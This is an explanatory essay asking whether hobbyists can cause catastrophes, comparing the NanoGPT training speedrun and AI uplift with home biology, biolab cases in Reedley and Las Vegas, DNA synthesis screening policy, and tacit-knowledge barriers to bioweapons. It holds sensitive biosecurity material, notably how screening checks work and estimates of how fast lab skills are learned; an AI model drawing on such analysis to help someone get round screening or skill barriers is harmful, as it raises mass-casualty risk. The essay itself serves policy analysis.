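# Can amateurs cause a catastrophe at home? Biology and machine learning compared

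## What is the claim that amateurs with home equipment cannot cause a catastrophe?

The claim is that nobody with home equipment can cause a catastrophe, because the really dangerous things need resources that only states and large organisations command. It is a common reassurance to people worried about the democratisation of genetic engineering and machine learning. Democratisation is the spread of a technical capability from a few institutions to many individuals because it becomes cheaper, the tools become easier to use or people share what they know. Both fields grew up in institutions, but a person can now alter bacteria in a garage or run a capable AI model on a gaming computer. A hobbyist is someone who experiments outside any institution, with their own money and equipment, however much training they have. A novice is someone with little or no training in the field in question. Many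 home biologists hold science degrees, so a hobbyist need not be a novice.

People rarely argue for this at length, but a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, a web forum where many readers worry about AI risk, came close. Larry Dial's post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) described recent progress in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Some readers thought the post should not be on the forum. Dial compared their worry to asking whether an eleventh-grade chemistry class will lead to nuclear weapons. Another commenter preferred a comparison with biology, saying that students should not try to grow a dangerous pathogen that nobody has managed to grow before, but may look for better ways to grow common bacteria, and that the speedrun is like growing common bacteria.

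### What the speedrun measures

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer works through a large body of text and, after each batch, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a small amount of data, using a small fraction of the original compute. Running a model means feeding it text and reading the output while the parameters stay fixed, and a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the training compute. A home computer may therefore be able to run or fine-tune a model that it could never have trained from scratch.

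The speedrun tests only training. Contestants train a model of 124 million parameters to a fixed quality on eight Nvidia H100s, which are data-centre chips, and the shortest time wins. Under the rules in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, they may not change the stream of training text and must repeat the run enough times to rule out luck, but they may change almost everything else. The target is a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Loss is the average of −ln *p* over text that the model has not trained on, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−3.28, or about 1 in 27. This quality matches that of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI built in 2019, and is very far below that of a frontier model, one of the most capable models at a given date.

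The baseline, set in May 2024, was a 45-minute run with code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Contestants had cut the time to about three minutes by January 2025, and to 2 minutes 20 seconds by the time Dial wrote. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the record was 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds). In May, djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, reported a time of 81.2 seconds from a course project by three Yale students. Their final changes came to about fifteen lines of code. A month later, an AI system from the developer Recursive reached 77.5 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*.

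None of these people needed to own the machine. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, puts the price of renting eight H100s at around $24 an hour, so a run of 77.5 seconds costs about fifty cents, not counting set-up and the many failed attempts behind each record. Dial mentions having less money after three months of this work. djdumpling writes that the Yale students' instructors provided their chips. The contest's organiser, Keller Jordan, did the official timing on another company's hardware. The code also runs on fewer chips, but more slowly. The records, though, were set in data centres that the contestants used remotely, so in machine learning "home equipment" has to include whatever someone can rent with a laptop and a credit card.

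### Who argued what

The objectors on LessWrong did not think that faster training of a tiny model would kill anyone. One wrote that the forum should not advance capability research, work that makes AI more able, for its own sake, "however trivially", and added that a good post of this kind was worse than a bad one. The same commenter granted that material already well known elsewhere would have been neutral. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. Another commenter defended the post on the same ground, saying that the contest is famous and competent people know about it. This commenter even considered the news useful, because observers had wrongly thought the contest was exhausted after a fifteenfold improvement in about eight months.

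Dial at first gave a different defence, that work on capabilities gives quick feedback and so builds the understanding anyone will need to make advanced AI safe. A commenter who had once done similar work replied that this quick feedback is the problem, because people can work to raise a score on capabilities but have no such score for alignment, the work of making AI pursue what people intend. The commenter follows the field but doesn't share their own ideas publicly, to avoid advancing the frontier even slightly, and said that if everyone did the same, AI would advance only when advancing was a good idea.

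The chemistry comparison was the answer to that. Dial had looked at language models in free time for six months and had come up with most of the 20% improvement. The ideas were "pretty surface level", and the large laboratories were presumably far ahead. The commenter who preferred biology objected that AI is a "wide and shallow" field, where a student's experiment might be new.

The two comparisons differ over how far a beginner is from the edge of knowledge. In the nuclear comparison, a student in a school laboratory has much to learn before building a weapon, and also needs a material that no school has. In the other, the field is wide and shallow, so a beginner can reach the open questions quickly, and there are more of them than there are experts to answer them. Dial's own history fits both comparisons, though awkwardly. Dial made improvements in six months of spare time, and the post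 notes that many of them had not been published outside the contest's code. That is roughly what one would expect in a shallow field, but nobody in the thread could check whether the big companies had found the same things privately. The biology commenter still judged the speedrun very unlikely to help those companies, and only advised watching for the point where hobby work becomes something "the frontier labs might use".

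### The claim in three premises

Taken apart, the reassurance has three premises:

1. A catastrophe needs some scarce resource. This may be a rare material, a costly facility or a great deal of computing power, or it may be tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by practice or from one another.
2. People at home lack that resource and cannot get it.
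3. Nothing that they make or publish supplies it to anyone else.

If all three premises are true, no hobbyist can cause a catastrophe. The first two rule out causing one alone, and the third rules out causing one through others. Each premise could be false even if the other two are true, and the argument fails if any one is. A catastrophe might still be unlikely, perhaps because the few people who could cause one do not want to, but that would not show that amateurs cannot cause one.

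The claim also depends on what counts as a catastrophe, and people use the word very differently. In the LessWrong thread the examples were nuclear weapons, a bioweapon and, for one commenter, AI systems that override human autonomy. The computer scientist Bill Joy, in an essay of 2000, was concerned with the survival of the species. Critics of home laboratories often mean something much smaller, such as an infection that stays local. Here a catastrophe is an event that kills many thousands of people or does comparable harm across a country or more. A fatal accident in one garage would therefore not refute the claim, but an epidemic on that scale would, even if it fell well short of extinction.

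### When knowledge is enough

Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" is the best-known attack on the first premise. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* magazine that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics differ from the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction, which had needed massive research facilities (The Register, 2000). The newer technologies "will not require large facilities or rare raw materials", Joy wrote, as quoted in a news report on the website of IATP, a policy institute. Joy argued that knowledge alone would be enough, so individuals and small groups could for the first time cause accidents and abuses on this scale.

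According to The Register, the three technologies share the potential for destructive self-replication. A bomb does damage in proportion to the material collected for it, but something that copies itself gathers its own material, so the starting amount hardly matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later raised the same doubt about scarcity in a thought experiment about "easy nukes", nuclear weapons that anyone could make from ordinary materials.

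John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid answered in 2001 that Joy's picture left out social factors. When *Wired* returned to the essay in 2008, its reporter found that the technologies were not yet advanced enough for the scenario. "Knowledge alone" was also a strong phrase, since a person can know how a procedure works and still fail at it for months. Today's AI only partly fits Joy's description. Training a frontier model requires the kind of massive facility that Joy expected to become unnecessary, but the finished model is a file that can be copied with very few resources.

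### When the resource comes within reach, or reaches someone else

The second premise can fail even where a resource is scarce, because scarce resources can become affordable. When OpenAI trained the full-sized GPT-2 in 2019, the computing cost about $43,000. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figure of about $73 for a slightly better result in January 2026, from three hours on a rented machine with eight H100s. GPT-2 is harmless and now far behind the frontier, so the example doesn't show that a hobbyist can train a dangerous model, but it shows how quickly the cost of reaching a given capability can fall.

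An amateur may also get the resource from someone else. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, whose developer has already paid for the training. In biology, companies make DNA to order. This is why synthesis screening matters, in which the companies check what a customer is ordering and who the customer is. Skill can also come from outside, for example from a tool. Researchers call the help a tool gives uplift, meaning how much more likely a person is to succeed at a task, or how much faster, with the tool than with what they would otherwise have used.

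AI systems already supply some of that skill in the speedrun. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models on a version of the contest in which the fewest training steps win. The models worked without internet access for up to eight days at a stretch. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record. No model found a fundamentally new method. The AI replaces the expertise here, but a hobbyist who wanted to repeat this would still have to pay to rent eight data-centre chips for days.

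The speedrun is a test case for the third premise, and it shows that an idea can get from a small open project into the largest models, which the premise rules out. The third record, set in October 2024, introduced Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that training uses to turn errors into parameter changes). METR notes that Muon has since been used in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large Chinese models. The contestants did not need the computing power to train such models, because the companies that adopted Muon had it. Nothing about this was catastrophic, and Muon's inventors were not beginners. They built on a research paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, and Bernstein shares the credit for the record.

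The path seems narrow. METR sorted the 77 records by where their ideas came from. Ideas that contestants took ready-made from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas they adapted added a further factor of 3.0, and their own inventions a further factor of 1.6. The contest has mostly drawn on knowledge from the research world, which supports Dial's modesty. But inventions have become more common. Only one of the first twenty records relied on an invention, compared with a third of those after January 2025, though inventions that work at small scale may not work in large models.

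### Misuse, accident and shared discovery

Work in a home laboratory or on a home computer can cause harm by three routes. The claim that amateurs cannot cause a catastrophe usually addresses the first, deliberate misuse, which requires one person or a small group to have both the intent and the means to do harm. That combination is presumably rare.

Without meaning any harm, a home biologist might let something escape, or a programmer might start an AI agent that does things nobody intended. The risk of such accidents depends more on the number of hobbyists than on their character. If each of *N* independent experiments has a chance *p* of ending in disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In a hypothetical case where *p* is one in a million and *N* is 100,000, that chance is almost 10%. If no home experiment can end in disaster, *p* is zero and the number of hobbyists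 makes no difference, so it matters a great deal whether "cannot" is literally true. Training can lower or raise the risk, because skilled people make fewer mistakes but also attempt things that a novice could not.

People on LessWrong worried that a hobbyist might publish a discovery in good faith and that a stranger with more resources or worse intentions would use it to do harm. The discovery may well be dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, with the hobbyist seeing only the benefit. Neither checks on customers nor careful laboratory practice would prevent this. Restraint about publishing would help, but hobbyists lose more by it than professionals do. Dial, for example, had no colleagues, teachers or friends in AI, and posted partly in the hope of technical criticism from people who knew more.

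## What can a home biologist do, and what do materials prevent?

Dial worked on the speedrun without colleagues or teachers, but most home biologists work around other people. In 2013 the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, published a survey of a few hundred do-it-yourself biologists, and only 8% worked exclusively in a home laboratory. Most of the rest used a shared space, such as a community laboratory or a hackerspace (a members' workshop, usually for electronics). The survey probably missed the people who most want to be left alone, so the true share who work alone may be higher.

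### Who does biology outside institutions

The amateur biology movement is about twenty years old. In 2005 the synthetic biologist Rob Carlson wrote in *Wired* that the era of garage biology had arrived, because surplus equipment had made a basic DNA laboratory cheap. Enthusiasts founded the website DIYbio.org in 2008 to share techniques. Within a few years they also opened community laboratories, among them Genspace in Brooklyn and BioCurious in Silicon Valley, where members share equipment and take classes.

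Nobody has a good count of amateur biologists. DIYbio.org's page *Safety*, written in the movement's early years, put its informal network at more than 2,000 people. The site's directory now lists 64 community laboratories and over 30 active groups worldwide. It is hard to estimate the number of experiments from these figures, because a member may have taken one evening class or may do experiments every weekend.

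A typical first project is to put the gene for a glowing protein into harmless bacteria, which schools also do. Other hobbyists identify the species in their food from its DNA or build cheap versions of laboratory machines. More ambitious projects have tended to go slowly. Glowing Plant raised almost half a million dollars from the public in 2013 to make plants that light up, but gave up in 2017 without a plant bright enough to sell. It had trained staff and far more money than most hobbyists, and its goal was harmless and popular.

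The participants are often well educated. Eireiner, who studied the movement in 2025, reports that many members hold advanced degrees in the natural sciences.

Self-experimenters are a smaller and much more visible group. In 2017 the biohacker Josiah Zayner injected himself in front of an audience with DNA intended to edit a muscle gene, with little apparent effect. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, warned that year that selling gene therapies for people to use on themselves is illegal. More recently, some people have been injecting unapproved peptides, short chains of amino acids that they mix at home on the advice of internet forums. The FDA sent more than 50 warning letters to sellers and pharmacies in 2024 and 2025. Some of these people may well harm themselves, but peptides do not copy themselves or spread between people, so even a widely used harmful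 one would harm only those who took it.

### Codes, the FBI and the law

Hobbyists began to regulate themselves early, partly because they expected governments to do it if they didn't. In 2011, groups in Europe and North America drafted codes of ethics that ask members to work openly, safely and for peaceful purposes, but carry no penalties. In January 2013, DIYbio.org and the Wilson Center started Ask a Biosafety Expert, a service in which professionals answered questions from anyone. It ran for several years.

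In *DIYbio*, an article for *The Scientist*, Kuiken cites the community's safety efforts as evidence that it can police itself. Kuiken thinks critics overestimate what hobbyists can do and underestimate their ethics. The article's best example is Genspace, which recruited an outside board of academic, government and industry professionals in 2011. The board answers safety questions, reviews some projects and checks that members follow the federal guidelines on genetic engineering. Kuiken worked at the Wilson Center and helped write its survey, so this is a sympathetic source. The argument is persuasive about people who join a community laboratory, because other members see what they are doing, but it applies much less to someone who never joins one.

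The FBI has tried to reach hobbyists who don't join groups through those who do. Its agents began attending hobbyists' meetings around 2009 and paid for a large one in California in 2012, hoping that members would recognise worrying behaviour and know whom to call. Some European participants disliked the arrangement. American hobbyists had a reason to want it, because they remembered what happened to Steve Kurtz, an artist who worked with bacteria. When his wife died in her sleep in 2004, emergency workers noticed laboratory equipment in the house, and the FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. Prosecutors eventually charged him with mail and wire fraud over harmless bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008.

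Such misunderstandings may still happen. In July 2026, *FBI swarms Irvine teen scientist's 2nd home after rental house raid* (Silva, 2026) reported that hazardous-materials crews had been to the home of an 18-year-old graduate in California for the second time that year. The graduate was doing independent cancer research, and the family's lawyer called it a misunderstanding over legal chemicals. If hobbyists expect raids, the sensible ones may stop talking to the authorities.

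The United States has the largest amateur biology movement and some of the lightest rules. A person there needs no licence to alter harmless bacteria at home. Howell (2026) explains in *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* that most American biosafety rules apply only to federally funded research, and that several of the best-known documents are guidelines without legal force. The exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls the most dangerous organisms and toxins and carries legal penalties.

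Canada requires a licence for anyone who works with a microbe that can cause human disease, whoever pays for the work, but not for those who work only with harmless strains. Its public health agency also keeps in touch with amateur groups. Canada's amateur biology movement is small, and its laboratories rely on universities for space and equipment because they cannot get federal research money.

In Britain, anyone who wants to genetically modify an organism, even a harmless one, must first assess the risks and notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. According to Eireiner, British community biology has declined since peaking around 2016 or 2017, and several laboratories have closed.

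The timing of the notification rules fits poorly with some observers' claim that the rules closed laboratories, though paperwork and fees could wear out a club run by volunteers. The current regulations date from 2014, before the peak, and the 2000 regulations already required people to notify the regulator before using premises for genetic modification. High rents, tired volunteers and the pandemic could each have closed laboratories too. The comparison with America doesn't show that light rules made the movement grow there, because the United States also has more money, more cheap second-hand equipment and more biologists.

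### The record of harm

There is no known case of an outbreak starting in a home or community laboratory, or of a hobbyist's organism killing a bystander. The incidents on record are small. In 2017, Bavarian authorities found disease-causing bacteria in a mail-order gene-editing kit that should have contained only a harmless strain. The European Union's disease-control agency judged the public health risk very low. The German government responded by reminding hobbyists that genetic engineering outside a licensed laboratory is an offence.

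A clean record limits how large the risk per experiment is likely to be. If we use the earlier formula for accidents, set the chance of no disaster in *n* experiments, (1 − *p*)^*n*, to 5% and solve for *p*, we get roughly 3/*n*. This is the largest risk per experiment that the record leaves reasonably plausible. Suppose, using invented and probably generous numbers, that 2,000 hobbyists had each done 50 experiments a year for 15 years, or 1.5 million experiments. A perfect record would then rule out a risk much above two in a million per experiment, but we could not use it to distinguish a risk of one in a million from no risk.

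A bigger problem is that hobbyists have mostly worked with organisms that don't cause disease. Their clean record is good evidence that putting a glowing gene into harmless bacteria is safe, which biologists already had other reasons to believe, but it is very weak evidence about what would happen if some hobbyists worked with something dangerous. The record depends partly on what hobbyists choose to work with and partly on what they can get.

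### What was in the Las Vegas house

Police and FBI agents searched two houses in Las Vegas on 31 January and 1 February 2026. They found refrigerators, vials of unknown liquid and laboratory equipment in the garage of one. Visitors had reported becoming "deathly ill". Some writers on home biology have since treated the house as proof that the legal, financial and practical barriers to a home laboratory have fallen.

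The owner, Jia Bei Zhu, had been in federal custody since 2023 because of an unauthorised laboratory in a warehouse in Reedley, California. A local official found the Reedley laboratory in late 2022 after noticing a garden hose. Investigators from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) identified at least 20 infectious agents there, including HIV and tuberculosis, and found a freezer labelled "Ebola".

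The FBI's results from Las Vegas were less alarming than the first reports. According to KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab*, most of the items were consistent with parts of medical test kits. The rest included some older influenza samples and components of the kind found in influenza vaccines. Full genetic sequencing showed that the influenza was neither new nor engineered, and the FBI saw no sign of a continuing threat to public health.

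These results cover very little of what was there. SNCTC's *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), a briefing by the counter-terrorism centre for southern Nevada, reports that 15 of the 1,266 samples recovered had been tested, or about 1%. The local police planned more tests. Many of the materials had also degraded in bad storage, as Howell notes, which limited what the FBI could identify. So the house may have contained something worse that has not been found yet or had degraded too much to identify.

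It is doubtful that the garage was a laboratory. The same briefing describes an attempt to open one in Las Vegas, for which items were moved from California to an unlicensed site and a house. In late 2023 the items went from one Las Vegas address to the house where the agents later found them. According to KTNV, investigators thought the items might be left over from this abandoned plan for a medical laboratory, or from Reedley. Howell writes that Zhu was apparently able to keep the Las Vegas laboratory running from custody, but the official findings describe only stored goods and evidence of test-kit fraud, with no experiments. TribLive's *1 person is arrested after a suspected biolab found at Las Vegas* reports that Zhu's lawyer denied that his client was involved in any biolab in the house.

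Zhu was also running a business, not pursuing a hobby. His Reedley operation sold fraudulent medical tests and received over $1.3 million in unexplained transfers from Chinese banks. In May 2026 a jury in Sacramento convicted him on all 12 counts, according to Mid Valley Times' *Reedley biolab operator found guilty on 12 counts of fraud* (2026). KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reports that his lawyers asked for a new trial in October and that the court moved his sentencing to 14 December. The other local case from the house is against its property manager, over the disposal of hydrochloric acid. Hydrochloric acid is an ordinary industrial chemical, but the charge falls under a Nevada law on weapons of mass destruction, according to Spears's *Police source describes falling deathly ill after entering garage*.

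The house is therefore poor evidence of what an amateur can do, because a company with money bought the materials for a commercial purpose and some of them ended up in a garage. The case is better evidence of what the authorities can detect. The materials sat in a short-term rental for about two years, and the investigation began only after people had fallen ill. The congressional committee that studied Reedley complained that nobody knows how many such places exist, because nobody monitors for them.

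The committee also concluded that the agents at Reedley were unlikely to infect a whole city or cause mass casualties. Howell replies that an attacker could still use them against particular people or a small area. That may be true, but such an attack would fall well below a catastrophe in the sense used here.

### Organisms, reagents and containment

In the nuclear comparison from the LessWrong thread, the student lacks enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a few very large plants can produce. No material in biology is scarce in quite this way, because pathogens occur in nature and multiply.

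Governments therefore have to make dangerous pathogens scarce by law. American controls stem largely from the case of Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with white supremacist connections who obtained plague bacteria by post in 1995. He was convicted only of wire fraud, because having the bacteria was not a crime. Congress ordered controls on transfers the next year. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it extended them to possession, so anyone who wants to hold an organism on the select agent list must now register and pass a security check. A home hobbyist has practically no chance of qualifying. The list covers only the most dangerous agents, and Howell would like buyers of other hazardous pathogens to have to identify themselves as well.

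Reagents, the enzymes and chemicals that laboratory work uses up, are a much weaker barrier. Most have many harmless uses, and governments do not control them. Their cost and many sellers' reluctance to deliver to private addresses do little more than slow a hobbyist down.

Laboratories contain organisms at four biosafety levels. The first, which suits most hobby work, is for organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and it requires little more than a clean bench and good habits. The upper levels require special ventilation, sealed rooms and trained staff, which no home has. These measures protect the worker and the neighbours, but an experiment can go ahead without them. Their absence deters people who understand the danger and want to stay alive, but someone reckless or ignorant can still do the same work with less protection. A lack of containment therefore helps somewhat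 against deliberate misuse but makes accidents worse.

Using any of these materials also takes hands-on skill. Custom DNA could weaken the controls on organisms. The list of select agents works by keeping people away from the physical organism, but a genome can be written as a sequence, and companies make DNA from written sequences. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) treats this as the moment that made it plain the technology was dual-use. A Canadian team's synthesis of horsepox virus, published in 2018, renewed the alarm. Professionals did this work in well-equipped laboratories, but it showed that controlling existing stocks of an organism is not enough.

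### How synthesis screening works

Synthesis screening is a check that companies run on orders for DNA before they make it. Software compares the sequence a customer has ordered with a database of sequences of concern, which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Most orders match nothing and go straight into production. A person reviews any match, because related organisms share a lot of harmless DNA and matches are often innocent. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the sequence. It can ask for more information, refuse the order or report it to the authorities.

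The sequence check and the customer check depend on each other. A vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order DNA from a dangerous virus, so the sequence alone cannot show whether an order is legitimate. Hobbyists differ most from professionals on the customer check, because they have no employer or safety committee to confirm the purpose of their work.

Audits have found screening incomplete. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes what Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, hopes to see by 2030. More than 80% of the companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it would screen orders and customers, and 90% would recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Published information would leave an attacker unsure which companies might let an order through. Legitimate customers would still get DNA cheaply and with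 little trouble.

### American policy from 2024 to late 2026

American companies started screening DNA orders voluntarily in the 2000s, using software developed by private groups, and the government later added guidance. The first real federal pressure came in April 2024, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* under President Biden's executive order on AI. Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from providers that followed the framework. The government used its position as a large customer because no law required companies to screen.

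The requirement was supposed to start in spring 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research that gave agencies 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They missed the deadline by 15 months. In the meantime the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of medical research, said it would keep to the 2024 version, while other agencies stopped implementing it.

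The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the biosecurity staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls it workable. People and organisations with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers by posing as an attacker, whereas the 2024 framework relied largely on suppliers' own assurances. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

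The new policy also has stronger rules for benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Most of them make only short pieces, and manufacturers sell them mainly to institutions. They matter to policy because a laboratory that owns one no longer sends its orders to a company that could check them. The 2024 framework dealt with the sale of the machines. Under the new policy, the machines must not run any job that verified screening software has not authorised. Limited offline use is allowed under conditions that NIST has approved.

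A hobbyist usually has no federal grant, so the policy does not bind them directly. It may still affect them if a supplier with both federally funded and private customers chooses to screen everyone's orders. Nothing requires suppliers to do so, and NTI wants Congress to make such screening a general duty. A later president can also rewrite the policy, since it is executive policy, and NIST's part depends on its budget.

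Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were pending in November. NTI asks their sponsors to merge them into a law that covers every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, whoever the buyer is. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules. NTI is aiming for early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the legislation.

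FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter of June 2026 that calls for mandatory screening of DNA orders. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, and so did leaders of American companies that make DNA. The manufacturers have a commercial reason to support a mandate as well as a public-spirited one, because a company that pays for screening has to compete with any that doesn't.

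### Europe, Britain and the honest customer

The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, as the American advocacy group ARI (2026) notes, but the proposal binds nobody until the European Parliament and the member states agree to it. In voluntary guidance published in October 2024, Britain asked companies to screen orders and customers, and asked buyers to prefer companies that do. It is oddly stricter with home biologists, who must by law notify the regulator before they modify a harmless microbe.

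DNA is easy to mail abroad, so one country's law has limited effect. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could spread without a treaty. If foreign companies had to screen orders to sell in the United States, many might screen all their customers.

A stricter system will probably inconvenience honest hobbyists most, since they have the fewest documents to show. A community laboratory can help by ordering for its members under its own name and keeping a record of their projects, but someone who works alone has to persuade a stranger at a DNA company that the project is harmless.

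## How much does hands-on skill hold amateurs back?

Even if a company accepts a hobbyist's DNA order, the hobbyist still has to make the experiment work. Beginners usually fail at first and often can't tell why, because written instructions leave out much of what an experienced person does without thinking. If this tacit knowledge is hard enough to acquire, that difficulty could partly make up for weaknesses in the controls on materials. Researchers disagree about how hard it is to acquire.

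### Weak, somatic and communal knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and later writers have divided the knowledge that people can't put into words into types. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) uses a classification that goes back to the sociologist Harry Collins.

Weak tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could write down but hasn't, perhaps because they don't want to share it or don't realise it matters. Suppose a laboratory's incubator runs two degrees too warm, and everyone who works there sets it lower out of habit. A newcomer who follows the written instructions will get worse results until somebody mentions the incubator.

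Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill. Much of molecular biology consists of moving tiny amounts of clear liquid from one tube to another, and a beginner may leave some behind without noticing. Telling beginners to be careful doesn't help much. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn this muscle memory from mentors, not by reading.

Communal tacit knowledge is spread across a team, so no member could leave with all of it. Jefferson and colleagues give an example from iGEM, a yearly competition in which student teams engineer biological systems. The members of one team each kept to the procedures they were good at, because teaching someone else would have taken too long. One student had planned to do both computer modelling and laboratory work, but gave up the laboratory work after a few weeks because there was no time to learn the basics.

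### The Soviet programme

The argument that tacit knowledge limited past weapons programmes comes mainly from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who studied the American, Soviet and Iraqi programmes. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) summarises their findings that each stage between an idea and a finished weapon needed different people in different teams, and that the work did not pass smoothly between stages.

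The best example of written instructions not being enough is a Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which was ordered to produce an anthrax weapon designed by a Russian institute. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that the factory received samples and extensive written instructions but still needed five years. Its staff learned what they were missing only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. They then spent three more years adapting the process to the site, and the result differed from the original. A smallpox weapon had the same problem when it moved from its designers to another facility.

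Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy made such problems worse, because people hiding a programme can't organise it in a way that helps staff learn from one another. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production facility in Kazakhstan, likewise concludes that success took more than money, recipes and equipment.

This is strong evidence that documents are not enough, since the people at Stepnogorsk were professionals with a state behind them. But they eventually succeeded. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a discussion of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, describes a Soviet programme that produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria despite rigid planning, secrecy and even faked results. The need for tacit knowledge made the weapons slow and expensive to develop. The book puts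 the cost at about $35 billion over sixty years, which no amateur has. However, a military weapon also has to survive storage and work on demand, so building one takes more kinds of expertise than some other harmful acts would.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was closer to an amateur group, though a very rich one. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its biological attacks in the early 1990s apparently harmed nobody, but its attacks with the nerve agent sarin in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill.

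*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) draws on interviews with leading members of the cult, some of them on death row. At the study's launch, Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said that skill partly explained the difference between the cult's biological and chemical programmes. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", he said, whereas a trained chemist can follow the recipe (quoted in CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The head of the cult's biological work had scientific training, but with viruses rather than bacteria.

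The cult was also badly run. Its leaders worked on the weapons themselves and exaggerated their progress to please its founder, Shoko Asahara. In 1990 the police arrested three of them over a fraudulent land purchase. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* says the cult mistook the arrests for the start of a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police knew nothing about. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

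Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, thinks Aum failed as much because it bungled the work as because the work was hard, and that a later group might be less inept. But so many things went wrong that fixing any one of them probably wouldn't have been enough. Aum is also a single, very strange case. An ordinary hobbyist has much less money than the cult had, but doesn't have to please a guru and can openly ask for help. Community laboratories exist partly to give that help, so they spread the hands-on skills that Danzig thought the cult lacked.

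### SecureBio's reply

In October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that their own profession relies too much on inexperience to keep people safe. They accept the distinction between weak, somatic and communal knowledge, but think it is the wrong one for judging risk, because some bodily skills are quick to learn and some expert judgement may be unnecessary for a dangerous outcome. They prefer to ask how long each skill takes to learn, and base their answers on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

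| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes of liquid | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented | Years |

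Jia and colleagues say that treating all of this as one barrier makes it look more formidable than it is. They point out that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, that 7,500 students compete in iGEM each year, and that teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but not that they can learn it in weeks or by themselves. A degree takes years, and students have teachers. iGEM teams get a lot of guidance from senior academics, as Jefferson and colleagues found, and the students with a background in biology still do most of the daily laboratory work. A count of competitors would also include the student who gave up the laboratory after a few weeks. The teenagers at home are better evidence, though nobody knows how many others tried and failed. The times in the table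 are estimates by experienced scientists. The closest thing to a direct test is a trial in which the research group Active Site watched novices attempt laboratory tasks, mainly to see whether AI helped them.

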